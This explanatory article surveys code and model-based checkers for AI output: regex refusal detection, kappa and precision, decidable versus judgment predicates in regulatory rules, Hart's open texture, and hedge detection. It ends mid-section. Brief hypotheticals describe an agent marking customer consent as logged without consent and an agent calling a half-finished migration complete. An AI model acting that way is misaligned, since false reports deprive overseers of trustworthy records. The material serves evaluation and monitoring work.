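# Rule-based and learned checkers for AI output, and why overconfidence, scope violations and missing reasoning are hard to check in code

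## Code checks, learned checkers and how their errors are counted

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, produce text and actions that nobody has approved in advance, so developers who build products on them need an automatic way to tell whether the output is acceptable. A *checker* takes the output, or the record of what an agent did, and decides whether it meets one requirement, such as "the reply is valid JSON" or "the refund is no larger than the order". Some checkers are programs written by hand, and others are trained models. Hand-written programs work well for checking format, counts and exact values. They work much less well for detecting overconfidence (a reply that sounds surer than it should), actions that go beyond what the user authorised, and answers that leave out their reasoning.

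Developers use checkers to score a model in an evaluation, to block or release its output in a running product, and to reward it during training. One checker can serve more than one of these purposes. *LIFT* (2026) describes a training set from the makers of IFBench, a test of whether models follow exact instructions, that reuses the test's checking programs as rewards. A wrong verdict has a different effect in each use. In an evaluation, it shifts a score. In a running product, it withholds a good answer from a customer or sends out a bad one. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, it pushes the model towards the checker's mistake.

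### Code checks

A code check uses a fixed program to reach its verdict. The simplest kind is exact match, which compares the output with an expected string. A regular expression ("regex") is a pattern that can match many strings, so one line of code can find both "I can't" and "I cannot". A word list check flags any output that contains an entry on the list. A parser reads the output as structured data or program code and reports whether it is well formed, and the program can then compare individual fields. A test on stored state examines what changed in the system rather than what the agent said. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the test should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

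The guide describes code checks as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, but also as brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern, lacking in nuance and of limited use on subjective tasks. Brittle checks can understate a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and a researcher then found that the grading penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less constrained software set-up, it scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the grading alone. The guide also warns against checking that an agent made its tool calls in one prescribed order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer had not thought of.

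Code checks work best when the requirements are chosen to suit them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues deliberately built this way. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count, an exact number of bullet points, a given keyword, no commas, or everything in JSON. They left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because they thought the standard was too unclear. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a reply within the limit would pass even if it named the wrong builder.

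Even these checks make mistakes. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text break the match. Zhou and colleagues call this a false negative, because they treat an obeyed instruction as the positive result. When the aim is to find violations, the same error is a *false alarm*, meaning that the checker rejects acceptable output. To reduce these errors, they added a second, looser score. The strict score checks only the unchanged reply. The loose score checks eight versions, made by removing or keeping the bold marks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and accepts the reply if any version passes. In November 2023, GPT-4 passed on 76.9% of prompts under the strict score and 79.3% under the loose one. The loose score can also miss a violation, since a reply slightly over its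 word limit may pass once the program has deleted a line.

The later benchmark in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out the all-uppercase and all-lowercase instructions because models often got 90–100% of them right. IFBench has 58 types of constraint, each with its own verification function, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). The same paper uses a language model to evaluate instructions that code cannot verify. Code checks written for one language do not always work in another. For example, counting words by the spaces between them works in English but not in Chinese. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) includes rules for the differences between the two languages.

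### Learned checkers

A learned checker uses a trained model to judge output. A *classifier* sorts text into fixed categories such as "refusal" and "not a refusal", as content-moderation tools do. A *reward model* learns from people's comparisons of replies and scores each new reply, and training then tries to raise that score. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that is given the output to assess and the requirement in plain words, often as a rubric (a written list of criteria).

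Anthropic says model-based graders are flexible, capture nuance, and can handle open-ended tasks and free-form text. However, they can give different verdicts on the same input, they cost more to run than code, and someone has to calibrate them against human judgement. They also have biases, such as favouring long answers. Anthropic recommends using deterministic graders where possible and model graders where necessary. The guide's sample task, a refund for a frustrated customer, shows a typical division between the two. Code confirms that the ticket is resolved and that the refund is at most $100, while a model grader with a rubric decides whether the agent showed empathy.

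### Two meanings of "rule-based"

People usually call a check "rule-based" when it is written in code. In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), however, the rules are English sentences, and a language model grades outputs against them.

The team wanted a model to refuse dangerous requests in a particular manner, with a short apology, a plain statement that it could not help, and no lecture. They split this policy into yes-or-no propositions, for instance "Response contains a short apology." For each proposition a grader model reads the request and the reply and answers yes or no. The probabilities it gives to the two words yield an estimate, φ, of how likely the proposition is to be true. The reward for a reply is then

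R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. The team fits the weights w on synthetic sets of replies whose correct ranking follows from the policy, so that better replies come out with higher totals. The adding-up is simple arithmetic, but every number in it comes from a trained model, and so the whole thing is a learned checker.

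Mu and colleagues split the policy because they had observed that language models classify narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. Their results partly support this. The largest grader was right 98.3% of the time on whether a reply states an inability to comply, and 82.9% on whether it answers the request completely and accurately. Grader size mattered at least as much, with mean accuracy over all propositions at 93.6% for the largest grader and 43.8% for the smallest. The team measured accuracy on the same labelled replies it had used to tune the grader's prompts, which probably inflated these figures.

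Human raters found that a model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content in 100% of cases but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method in its products since the launch of GPT-4, but the method is harder to apply to subjective matters such as the quality of an essay.

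### Counting the errors

Suppose a shop's assistant replies to 100 harmless customer questions and is required not to refuse any of them. A person reads every reply and finds 20 refusals. A regex that matches "I can't" or "I'm sorry" flags 18 replies, of which 12 are refusals.

| | Refusal | Not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex flags it | 12 | 6 false alarms | 18 |
| Regex does not flag it | 8 false passes | 74 | 82 |
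| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A *false pass* is a violation that the checker lets through. One of the eight false passes might read "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request", the wording OpenAI's model used to refuse in Mu and colleagues' experiments. The regex misses it because it contains neither of the phrases the regex looks for. One of the six false alarms might read "I'm sorry for any confusion. Your parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday." This reply answers the customer, but the regex flags it because it matches the polite apology.

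*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 12 out of 18, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of violations the checker catches, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. Adding "I cannot" and "my apologies" to the pattern would raise recall but would probably also cause more false alarms.

The regex and the reader agree on 86 replies out of 100, which sounds respectable until one notices that a program that never flagged anything would agree on 80. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic that Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

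κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged replies at random at their own overall rate. The regex flags 18% of replies as refusals and the reader flags 20%, so by chance they would both flag 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036 of the replies and both leave 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656 unflagged, for a total of 0.692. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or about 0.55. The program that never flags anything gets 0, and perfect agreement gets 1. By a common convention, which *BLUEX v2* (2026) follows, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect".

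Real phrase lists make both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the phrases. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used a regex to count how often models refused to help students defending computer networks in a competition. Its patterns included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", phrases that a helpful answer about malware may well contain. On 200 replies that people had also labelled, the regex flagged 50% and the people 35%, with 80.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.60. Those figures imply 35 false alarms and 5 false passes, which give a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.93. Raw agreement is lower than in the shop example, but kappa is higher because chance agreement is only 0.50 here. Campbell and colleagues describe the 200 replies as a random sample, which is hard to reconcile with the regex flagging only 12.2% of all 2,390 conversations,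 so the precision may not hold for the full set.

On 50 labelled replies, the phrase list in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) raised no false alarms but caught only 36% of the refusals. A small safety classifier caught 84% and correctly classified 88% of the other replies. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reported false alarms on replies that first object to a question and then answer it, and fixed them in code by checking for a yes or no before checking for an apology.

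Learned checkers usually do better at this task, but not always. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) compared refusal detectors with human labels. Keyword matching got a kappa of 0.37 and took practically no time, while GPT-4o as a judge got 0.79 and took about 260 seconds for one pass over the benchmark. Mistral-7B, a far smaller model, reached 0.81 in 11 seconds after the team trained it on the human labels. MD-Judge, an evaluator from another safety benchmark, scored 0.36, no better than keyword matching.

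A checker's kappa can change a lot from one test set to another. WildGuard, a safety classifier, had a kappa of 0.61 on *SORRY-Bench* and 0.93 in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where plain string matching also reached 0.80. Differences between the test sets explain much of the gap. *SORRY-Bench* includes replies to requests that were translated, enciphered or reworded persuasively, whereas *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scored detectors only on replies about which the human annotators agreed. A developer whose outputs differ from those in a test set therefore has to measure kappa again.

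What an agreement score means also depends on the people the checker is compared with. Where humans agree with each other at about 0.80, as in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a checker that agrees with them at 0.79 is about as good as another person. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 between judges and human experts across ten studies, and the lower ones may not all be due to bad judges. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge of citation fields agreed with a human at 0.67. The figure rose to 0.84 when two fields were left out because the judge and the human had counted partial matches differently in them.

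Some requirements have no firm human answer to measure a checker against. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), the two annotators had an agreement score of 0.85 on whether a reply was a refusal, but 0.20 on whether it was well grounded in psychology, which depends more on judgement than on anything a fixed procedure could look up.

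## Which requirements a program can settle

Most written requirements mix conditions that a program can settle with conditions that it cannot. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. An adviser has a conflict of interest if, for example, she recommends shares in a company that she partly owns. The rule contains two yes-or-no conditions, or *predicates*. A program can check whether the disclosure went out in time by using two timestamps and a list of public holidays. Deciding whether the conflict is material, meaning important enough that the client ought to know about it, takes judgment. An adviser who owns half the company has a material conflict, and one who holds ten of its shares through a pension fund probably does not, but careful people could disagree about an adviser whose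 sister works there.

A *decidable predicate* is one that a fixed procedure can settle from stated facts without interpretation. A *judgment predicate* depends on interpretation, degree or value. Rhodes borrows the word "decidable" from the theory of computation only as an analogy. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Comparing ten thousand pairs of dates by hand is tedious, but each comparison is decidable. "Material" is a judgment predicate even though owning half the company is obviously material, because no procedure fixed in advance sets its boundary.

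A program can check the deadline only after someone has defined when the period starts. If it starts when the adviser learns of the conflict, but the firm's system records only when she filled in a form, the program may pass a late disclosure even though it subtracts the dates correctly.

A developer can send a predicate to the wrong kind of checker in two ways. *Over-claiming* means giving a judgment predicate to code. A program written to verify materiality would in practice clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm would record compliance that nobody had assessed. *Under-claiming* means giving a decidable predicate to an LLM judge, so that the firm pays for a model call to compare two dates. Over-claiming is harder to notice because a wrongly cleared disclosure looks the same as a rightly cleared one, while wasted model calls show up on a bill. Long rules make both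 errors more likely. If each predicate independently has a 95% chance of reaching the right kind of checker, a rule with ten predicates has only a 60% chance of getting them all right.

### The same distinction in law

The same problem arises in law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958), a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, the wording doesn't determine the answer, so someone has to decide, and Hart thought a sensible decision would consider the rule's aim.

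Hart also described a judge who instead applies a fixed test, which is very close to a code check. Under the test, a vehicle is anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The rule then bans an electric toy car but allows a bicycle, which can't propel itself. It would also ban an electric wheelchair. Hart accepted that these conclusions follow logically from the test. He objected that the judge had taken three features of the standard case and treated them as the meaning of the word everywhere, whatever the consequences.

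Hart later called this feature of rules their *open texture*. The term comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* traces it to a 1945 paper in which Waismann ascribed open texture to most, but not all, empirical concepts. A word can be clear for decades and then become doubtful when something new appears. For example, someone who banned vehicles from a park in 1958 would not have considered whether a delivery robot counts as a vehicle.

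Hart still believed that rules have a core of settled cases. Without some settled cases, he argued, it would make no sense to say that rules control what courts decide. Lon Fuller, who debated him, doubted that there was such a core. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a military truck, in perfect working order, that serves as a war memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought no one could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

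If Hart is right, a checker can settle the plain cases in code and pass the doubtful ones to a person or a model. But if Fuller is right, even a case that looks entirely standard may need review, and the code can't detect that. Suppose a shop caps refunds at $100 and its agent refunds $140 because the shop charged a card twice. A program can compare 140 with 100 and find that the agent broke the cap, but it can't determine whether the shop wanted the cap to apply here, because it has no information about the cap's purpose.

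Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asked when it is worth settling such questions in advance. In his terms, a *rule* has content that is fixed before people act, like a numerical speed limit, while a *standard* has content that is decided afterwards, like a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to gather the information and foresee the cases. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every court, has to work out what they require. Rules therefore take less work overall for conduct that comes up often in much the same form, and standards take less for conduct that is rare or varied.

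The same calculation applies to checkers. Suppose a code check takes $400 of a developer's time to write, costs almost nothing to run, and replaces a judge that costs one cent per call. The code pays for itself after 40,000 uses, which a busy product may reach in a day. This assumes that the code is as accurate as the judge, and for a judgment predicate it often is not. A firm could replace "material" with "worth more than $10,000" to make the predicate decidable. The new rule would then miss a $9,000 stake that makes up most of an adviser's savings, and catch an $11,000 stake that is trivial to a millionaire. A firm may accept such errors in a policy it wrote itself, but it cannot reword a regulator's rule to suit its software.

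Adding detail to a requirement does not by itself make it a rule in this sense. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. Even if a developer gives an LLM judge three pages of guidance on materiality, the judge will still have to work out what "material" means for the adviser whose sister works at the company.

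### When two cases leave the same record

Some violations escape every checker, coded or learned, because the evidence is missing from what the checker reads. The argument has two premises:

1. A check computes a fixed function of the record it reads, so the same record always gets the same verdict.
2. Two cases can leave the same record even though one violates the requirement and the other does not.

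It follows that no check on that record is right about both cases.

One of the rules in Rhodes's study, written for a credit agent already in use, forbids the agent to set a field named `customer_consent_logged` to True without the customer's explicit consent. Suppose a check reads only this field. Ana agreed on the phone and Ben said he would think about it, but the agent set the field to True for both. Because the value is the same in both cases, the check must either miss the violation in Ben's case or raise a false alarm in Ana's. More elaborate code would have the same problem if it read only this field.

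Neither premise depends on the checker being code, so the argument applies equally to an LLM judge that sees only the field, however capable the judge is. A judge can give different answers on different runs, which breaks the first premise, but its average accuracy over Ben and Ana is still one half. If it answers "violation" with probability *p* whenever it reads this record, it is right about Ben with probability *p* and right about Ana with probability 1 − *p*, and these sum to 1 whatever *p* is.

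Background knowledge only lets a judge estimate which answer is likely. If 95% of a group of similar records come from customers who consented, a judge that passes them all will be right 95% of the time but will catch none of the violations.

To do better, the developer must change the record so that the second premise no longer holds. A checker that reads a transcript of the phone call can tell Ana's case from Ben's. Anthropic's test for a flight reservation in the database works the same way. It also matters who writes the record. The agent itself sets `customer_consent_logged`, so, as Rhodes points out, a check on that field confirms only what the agent reported. He would allow only fields that the surrounding system writes and the agent cannot.

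The argument always concerns a particular record, and it does not establish how often pairs like Ana and Ben occur. If an agent almost never sets the field wrongly, no transcript is needed. A wider record may also have gaps. For example, the transcript may not show whether the caller was the account holder.

### Why wording is hard for code in particular

Once the checker has the transcript, it has text that differs between the two cases, and the remaining problem is to recognise when a customer consents. A language model does this fairly well because it has learned from a lot of text how people say things. A programmer has to write rules for recognising consent, and runs into difficulties that the model's developer mostly avoids.

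A regular expression can match many variations of one sentence structure, but people can express the same meaning in many different structures. A pattern with five positions and four alternatives at each matches 4⁵, or 1,024, sentences. An adviser with a conflict of interest might write "I own shares in this company", "My wife sits on their board", "They pay me for every client I send" or "You should know that I'm not neutral here." These sentences share no structure, and none contains the phrase "conflict of interest", so each needs its own pattern, as does any new wording with a different structure.

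One wording can also have several meanings, so a check can go wrong even when the phrase is on its list. "I have an interest in this company" may mean that the speaker owns shares in it or is just curious about it. "I have no conflict of interest here" contains a phrase that a word list would look for, but it denies that there is a conflict. If a programmer excludes matches that follow the word "no", the check will miss "There is no doubt that I have a conflict of interest."

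Detecting that a required disclosure is missing is harder still, because a program can only search for the forms of disclosure on its list and report a violation if it finds none. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 messages contain a proper disclosure, and that the list recognises 80% of those and never matches anything else. The check flags all 100 messages that lack a disclosure, but also 180 that have one, so its precision is only 100 out of 280, or 0.36. In a check for forbidden wording, the same gaps in the list would cause the program to miss violations instead.

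A program can easily check that some things are absent. IFEval can test for "no commas" because a comma has essentially one form. A firm can give disclosures a single form too, by requiring its agents to enter a prescribed sentence in a compulsory field. A program can then check the field for that sentence, though it still cannot tell whether the disclosure is complete.

### Whether a longer list would close the gap

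In principle, a program with a long enough list could do this job wherever people agree on the verdicts. There are finitely many texts of any given length, so a table could pair each one with the right verdict for the program to look up. A trained classifier is also a fixed program once its training has ended, and classifiers do recognise refusals and disclosures in unfamiliar words.

The difficulty is writing the list by hand. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still too many for anyone to read. In practice, a team extends its list by studying the cases the list missed. Early additions usually catch many cases, because a few stock phrases account for much of what people write. Later additions catch rarer phrases and add false alarms. The pattern "a stake in" catches "I have a stake in the company" but also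 wrongly flags "As a pensioner you have a stake in how this fund votes." The team can write an exception for that sentence, but the exception is also a pattern and will make its own mistakes.

The list also becomes outdated as models change, because a new model's apologies, hedges and refusals may use wording that the old model never produced. Hart observed that people keep inventing variants of familiar things, and the same is true of phrasing.

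A long list is the right tool for some jobs. If a product can send only forty fixed messages, a list of forty entries is complete. When a model writes freely, adding entries usually covers more cases, but not all of them. It doesn't help in the case of Ana and Ben, because their original records were identical, or in the case of the adviser's sister, because two people may agree on every fact and still disagree about what is material.

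### Whether models can sort the requirements

IFEval could be limited to instructions that code can check, but an agent at a bank or an insurer has to follow rules that somebody else wrote. Rhodes cites a count of over a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations alone. Rhodes tested whether language models can be relied on to sort the predicates that code can settle from those that need a judge.

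He collected 832 predicates from six sources. Two sources supplied clear cases. The 120 instructions from IFEval are decidable by design, while assessing replies to the 80 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat assistants, requires judgment. The harder cases were 175 predicates from the EU's AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, and 73 from the credit agent's rules. The remaining 328 were synthetic. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each had to label every predicate as either decidable or judgment. Several versions of the instructions and repeated tests with rewording brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

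The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 for each pair, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the 231 predicates from regulatory text. The table shows how often each model made each kind of error. Some of the regulatory figures follow from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgment called decidable | Regulatory text: decidable called judgment | Agent rules: judgment called decidable |
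|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

The low kappas make the models' judgments look more inconsistent than they were. The two models that disagreed most were GPT-4o, which labeled 41 of the regulatory predicates decidable, and Llama, which labeled 145. Llama's 145 included 39 of GPT-4o's 41. Their kappa was 0.20, but it could not have exceeded 0.23 even if Llama's list had included all 41, because kappa is low when one rater says yes so much more often than the other. The two models seem to have ranked the predicates similarly by how checkable they were but used very different thresholds for calling one decidable. That is still a serious problem for a developer who has to choose between them, since the choice determines whether code handles 18% of the predicates or 63%.

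Another language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, which makes the error rates less reliable but does not affect the kappas. Rhodes therefore repeated the test on 53 whole FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing any model's answers. Agreement between the models was again poor, at 0.34 to 0.48. On the regulatory predicates, two models had erred towards code and two towards a judge, but on the human-labelled rules all four erred towards a judge. Rhodes attributes this difference to the size of the units, since a fixed procedure can seldom settle a whole rule, but with one annotator and 53 rules, other explanations are possible.

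Every model called judgment predicates checkable more often on the credit agent's rules than on the regulatory text. GPT-4o went from the most cautious of the four models to the least cautious. Rhodes attributes this to the rules reading like software. A rule that mentions `customer_consent_logged` seems to require only a column lookup, so it is easy to overlook the harder question of whether the customer explicitly consented. When all four models agreed that a predicate in these rules was decidable, they were right 83% of the time, compared with 97% on regulatory text. Requiring several models to agree therefore gives less protection when they share a mistake.

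The percentages for the agent's rules come from very few cases. Only 24 of the 73 predicates counted as true judgment predicates, and all 73 came from a single agent. The agent's own rule-set marked 20 of the 24 for grading by both code and judgment, and Rhodes chose to count these as judgment predicates. Calling one of them decidable is a less serious error, since code can presumably do part of the grading. When he counted them as decidable instead, only four judgment predicates remained, of which GPT-4o misjudged three and Opus one. These counts suggest which way the models err, but they are much too small to support an error rate.

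Rhodes also tested whether the models would give the same answers after he put neutral wording around each predicate without changing its meaning. On predicates that had divided the models, Opus changed its answer 33% of the time and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on predicates they had agreed on. Sonnet's rate hardly differed between the two groups, and Llama changed its answer more often on the second group. Sonnet did give inconsistent answers when a language model paraphrased the predicates. Rhodes concludes that every model is unstable under at least one kind of rewording, but Llama's results support this only weakly.

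### What a more detailed rubric changed

The models might have disagreed only because the instructions were vague. To test this, Rhodes tried a rubric with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. He had said in advance that the objection would be supported if the share of contested predicates, those without a unanimous label, fell by more than five percentage points. It fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act and from 52% to 32% on the FINRA guidance, so by his own test the objection was largely correct. Rephrasing the original rubric had made no consistent difference.

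The new agreement was often wrong. With the detailed rubric, the models agreed unanimously on 71 regulatory predicates that had previously divided them, but their answer matched the reference label only 57.7% of the time. Where they had agreed without the extra guidance, they matched it 88.8% of the time, though Rhodes acknowledges that this compares hard predicates with easy ones. The detailed rubric did help, since the majority answer under the original rubric was right on only 49.3% of the same 71 predicates. But a program that always answered "decidable" would have scored 74.6%, because the reference labels classify that share of the 71 as decidable.

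In 29 of the 30 errors, the models called a decidable predicate a judgment one. The longer instructions seem to have made them cautious, which costs money but seldom lets a violation through. The result also depended on the examples. When Rhodes swapped the eight worked examples for eight equally correct ones and left the rest of the rubric alone, the accuracy of the new agreement rose to 75.9%. A team that tries only one set of examples can't know which result it got.

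On the credit agent's rules the detailed rubric left the contested share at 33%. Twelve predicates became unanimous and twelve others became contested.

Rhodes compares this to psychiatry, which rewrote its diagnoses as explicit criteria and, he says, gained agreement without accuracy. But the figures he cites fit the comparison badly. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians was below 0.40 for nine diagnoses, so the explicit criteria had not produced much agreement for those conditions.

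The study has one author, and its results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 both date from 2024, and the only reasoning model Rhodes added has just 14 billion parameters. That model labeled 92% of the judgment predicates in the agent's rules decidable, but its result is weak evidence about much larger models. Rhodes's remedy, a procedure called COVER, uses agreement between models only to choose which predicates to try writing as code, and then tests the code itself.

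## Detecting confident wording

To detect overconfidence, a checker must determine both how sure a reply sounds and how sure it should sound. How sure a text sounds to a reader is its *assertiveness*, which depends on the wording and not on the facts. The false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is as assertive as the true sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

Code can search for the many English words and phrases that make a claim more or less assertive. A *hedge* weakens a claim ("may", "probably", "it seems") and a *booster* strengthens one ("certainly", "clearly", "without doubt"). The simplest check for confident wording searches the text for boosters from a list.

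### A regex for four confident words

Suppose a developer wants to flag sentences that make an answer sound settled, and writes this pattern:

`\b(certainly|definitely|guaranteed|complete)\b`

The vertical bars separate the alternatives. Each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so "complete" doesn't match inside "incomplete". The developer also sets the program to treat capital and lowercase letters the same.

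| Sentence | Regex | Makes an answer sound settled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This fix is guaranteed to work. | Flags it | Yes | Correct |
| This is not a complete analysis. | Flags it | No | False alarm |
| The manual calls the pump "definitely safe", but it may not be. | Flags it | No | False alarm |
| Certainly! Here is the summary you asked for. | Flags it | No | False alarm |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | Does not flag it | Yes | False pass |

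These five sentences show four different causes of error, and a programmer would try to repair each one separately. Because the sentences were hand-picked, they can't show how often each error occurs in practice.

For the negated sentence, the programmer could ignore a match if "not", "no" or "never" is among the three words before it. As in the search for conflicts of interest, this exception lets some violations through, such as "Do not worry, it definitely works". The checker would also still wrongly flag "It would be wrong to call this analysis complete", which contains none of the three words. Adding "certain" to the list of confident words creates another problem, because "not" and "certain" can appear together both in a sentence that expresses doubt ("It is not certain that the pump failed") and in one that expresses none ("It is certain that the pump did not fail").

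To handle the quoted sentence, the programmer could make the check skip text inside quotation marks. But writers often report a claim without quotation marks, as in "The vendor claims that the pump is definitely safe", and the check would still flag that. It would also miss "As the manual rightly says, the pump is 'definitely safe'", where the writer endorses the quotation.

"Certainly!" at the start of a reply only means that the model agrees to do the task, but a rule that ignores the word there would also let through "Certainly, the bridge will hold." The word "complete" can be a verb, as in "complete the form", or an intensifier, as in "a complete waste of time". "The migration is complete" may be a serious overclaim by an agent that moved only half the files, but counting the files is a better check than searching for the word.

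### Adding hedges to the list

Subtracting a text's hedges from its boosters would not reliably correct these errors, because hedges are just as ambiguous. "May" can be a month or give permission, "could" can describe a past ability, and "appears" is not a hedge in "The error appears on line 12." If a coding assistant reports many errors this way, the checker would score its text as more cautious than it is.

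Subtraction also misrepresents how the words combine. "It is definitely possible that the test failed" contains one booster and one hedge, so its score is 0. "The test failed" contains neither and also scores 0, though it is far more assertive. In the longer sentence, "definitely" strengthens only the claim that failure is possible, so it doesn't cancel out "possible".

Hedges also differ in strength, and a list could give each one a number, such as 30% for "possibly" and 75% for "probably". *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) cites psychological studies finding that the numbers people assign to such words vary with context and expertise, although population averages are fairly consistent. A single number for each hedge would therefore reflect the average reader's interpretation but not how much readers disagree.

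A list could instead store the whole distribution of readers' answers for each hedge. Suppose readers of "likely" give figures from 55% to 90%, with an average of 72%, and a developer wants to flag wording that conveys more than 70% confidence. A check that used only the average would flag every "likely", but one that used the distribution could report that, say, six readers in ten would take the word to mean more than 70%, and the developer could decide whether that is too many. The program would still have to work out when the distribution applies, because the figures for "likely" are wrong for "not likely" and "more likely than last year".

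### What a hedge applies to

Researchers were already working on these problems in 2010, when the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) chose hedge detection for its shared task, a competition in which teams run their programs on the same labelled texts. The texts came from biomedical papers and from Wikipedia, where the hedges included vague attributions such as "some people say". In one part, programs had to identify the sentences that contained uncertain information. In the other, which used only the biomedical texts, they had to find each hedge and mark its *scope*, the words it applies to.

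A regex that searches for hedges does not identify their scope, the part of the sentence each hedge applies to. In "The drug probably reduced the pain, and the nurses recorded it every hour", "probably" applies to the drug's effect but not to the nurses' records. A sentence-level check that finds "probably" would treat both statements as cautious. To mark the scope, a program has to analyse the sentence's structure, because no fixed number of words before or after the hedge is always right.

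A hedge may also apply to many sentences. If a model writes "The following figures are rough estimates" and then gives ten figures, a reader will remember the warning for at least some of them, but a check that reads one sentence at a time will find ten unhedged claims. A check on the whole text would count one standard disclaimer at the end of a long reply as a hedge, even though the disclaimer may do little to change how sure the rest of the reply sounds.

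The CoNLL task covered only hedges, which are part of the problem. A sentence without a hedge isn't necessarily confident, since it may be a question, an instruction or a greeting.

### Confidence without a marker

The sentence about Sydney is the hardest of the five to fix because there is no word to add to the list. A plain statement in English already presents its content as fact, so boosters are optional, and writers often add one only when they expect disagreement.

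Some apparent boosters weaken a claim. "The keys must be in the car" suggests that the speaker has worked out where they are, while "The keys are in the car" suggests that the speaker knows. A checker that counts "must" as a booster would wrongly rate the first sentence as more confident. Exact figures can also make a claim sound confident. "The treatment works in 94.3% of patients" implies that somebody measured the rate, but it contains no word that would be on a list of boosters.

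A developer could reverse the check and flag every statement that has no hedge. That would catch the sentence about Sydney, but also "Paris is in France" and most sentences in any encyclopaedia. The check would correctly identify confident wording, but it would be of little use for finding overconfidence, because the confidence of most plain statements is justified. It would also have to recognise every possible hedge, so, like the search for missing disclosures, it would raise a false alarm when it met unfamiliar wording, such as "don't quote me on this".

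### Lists in other languages

Translating a list of confident words introduces new errors. The German word "sicher" can mean "certainly", "safe" or "secure", so a check for it would flag "Die Verbindung ist sicher" ("The connection is secure"). An English check for "certainly" avoids this error because English has separate words for these meanings.

Some languages express doubt inside the verb. In Turkish, "Ali geldi" means that Ali came, while "Ali gelmiş" usually conveys that the speaker heard or inferred it. A list of separate words would miss this ending. A checker could search for words that end in "-miş" or its three other spellings, but "gümüş", which means silver, also has one of those endings. A developer whose product answers in several languages would therefore need a separate list and set of exceptions for each language, and would have to test them against the judgment of its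 speakers.

### A tool that rejects overconfident phrases

Developers use phrase lists to detect confident wording. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional Meta-STPA, a tool in which a language model drafts safety analyses for engineers. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for finding hazards in a system such as a car's automatic brakes. Engineers list each action a controller can take and ask what would happen if the controller failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or continued it for too long or stopped too soon.

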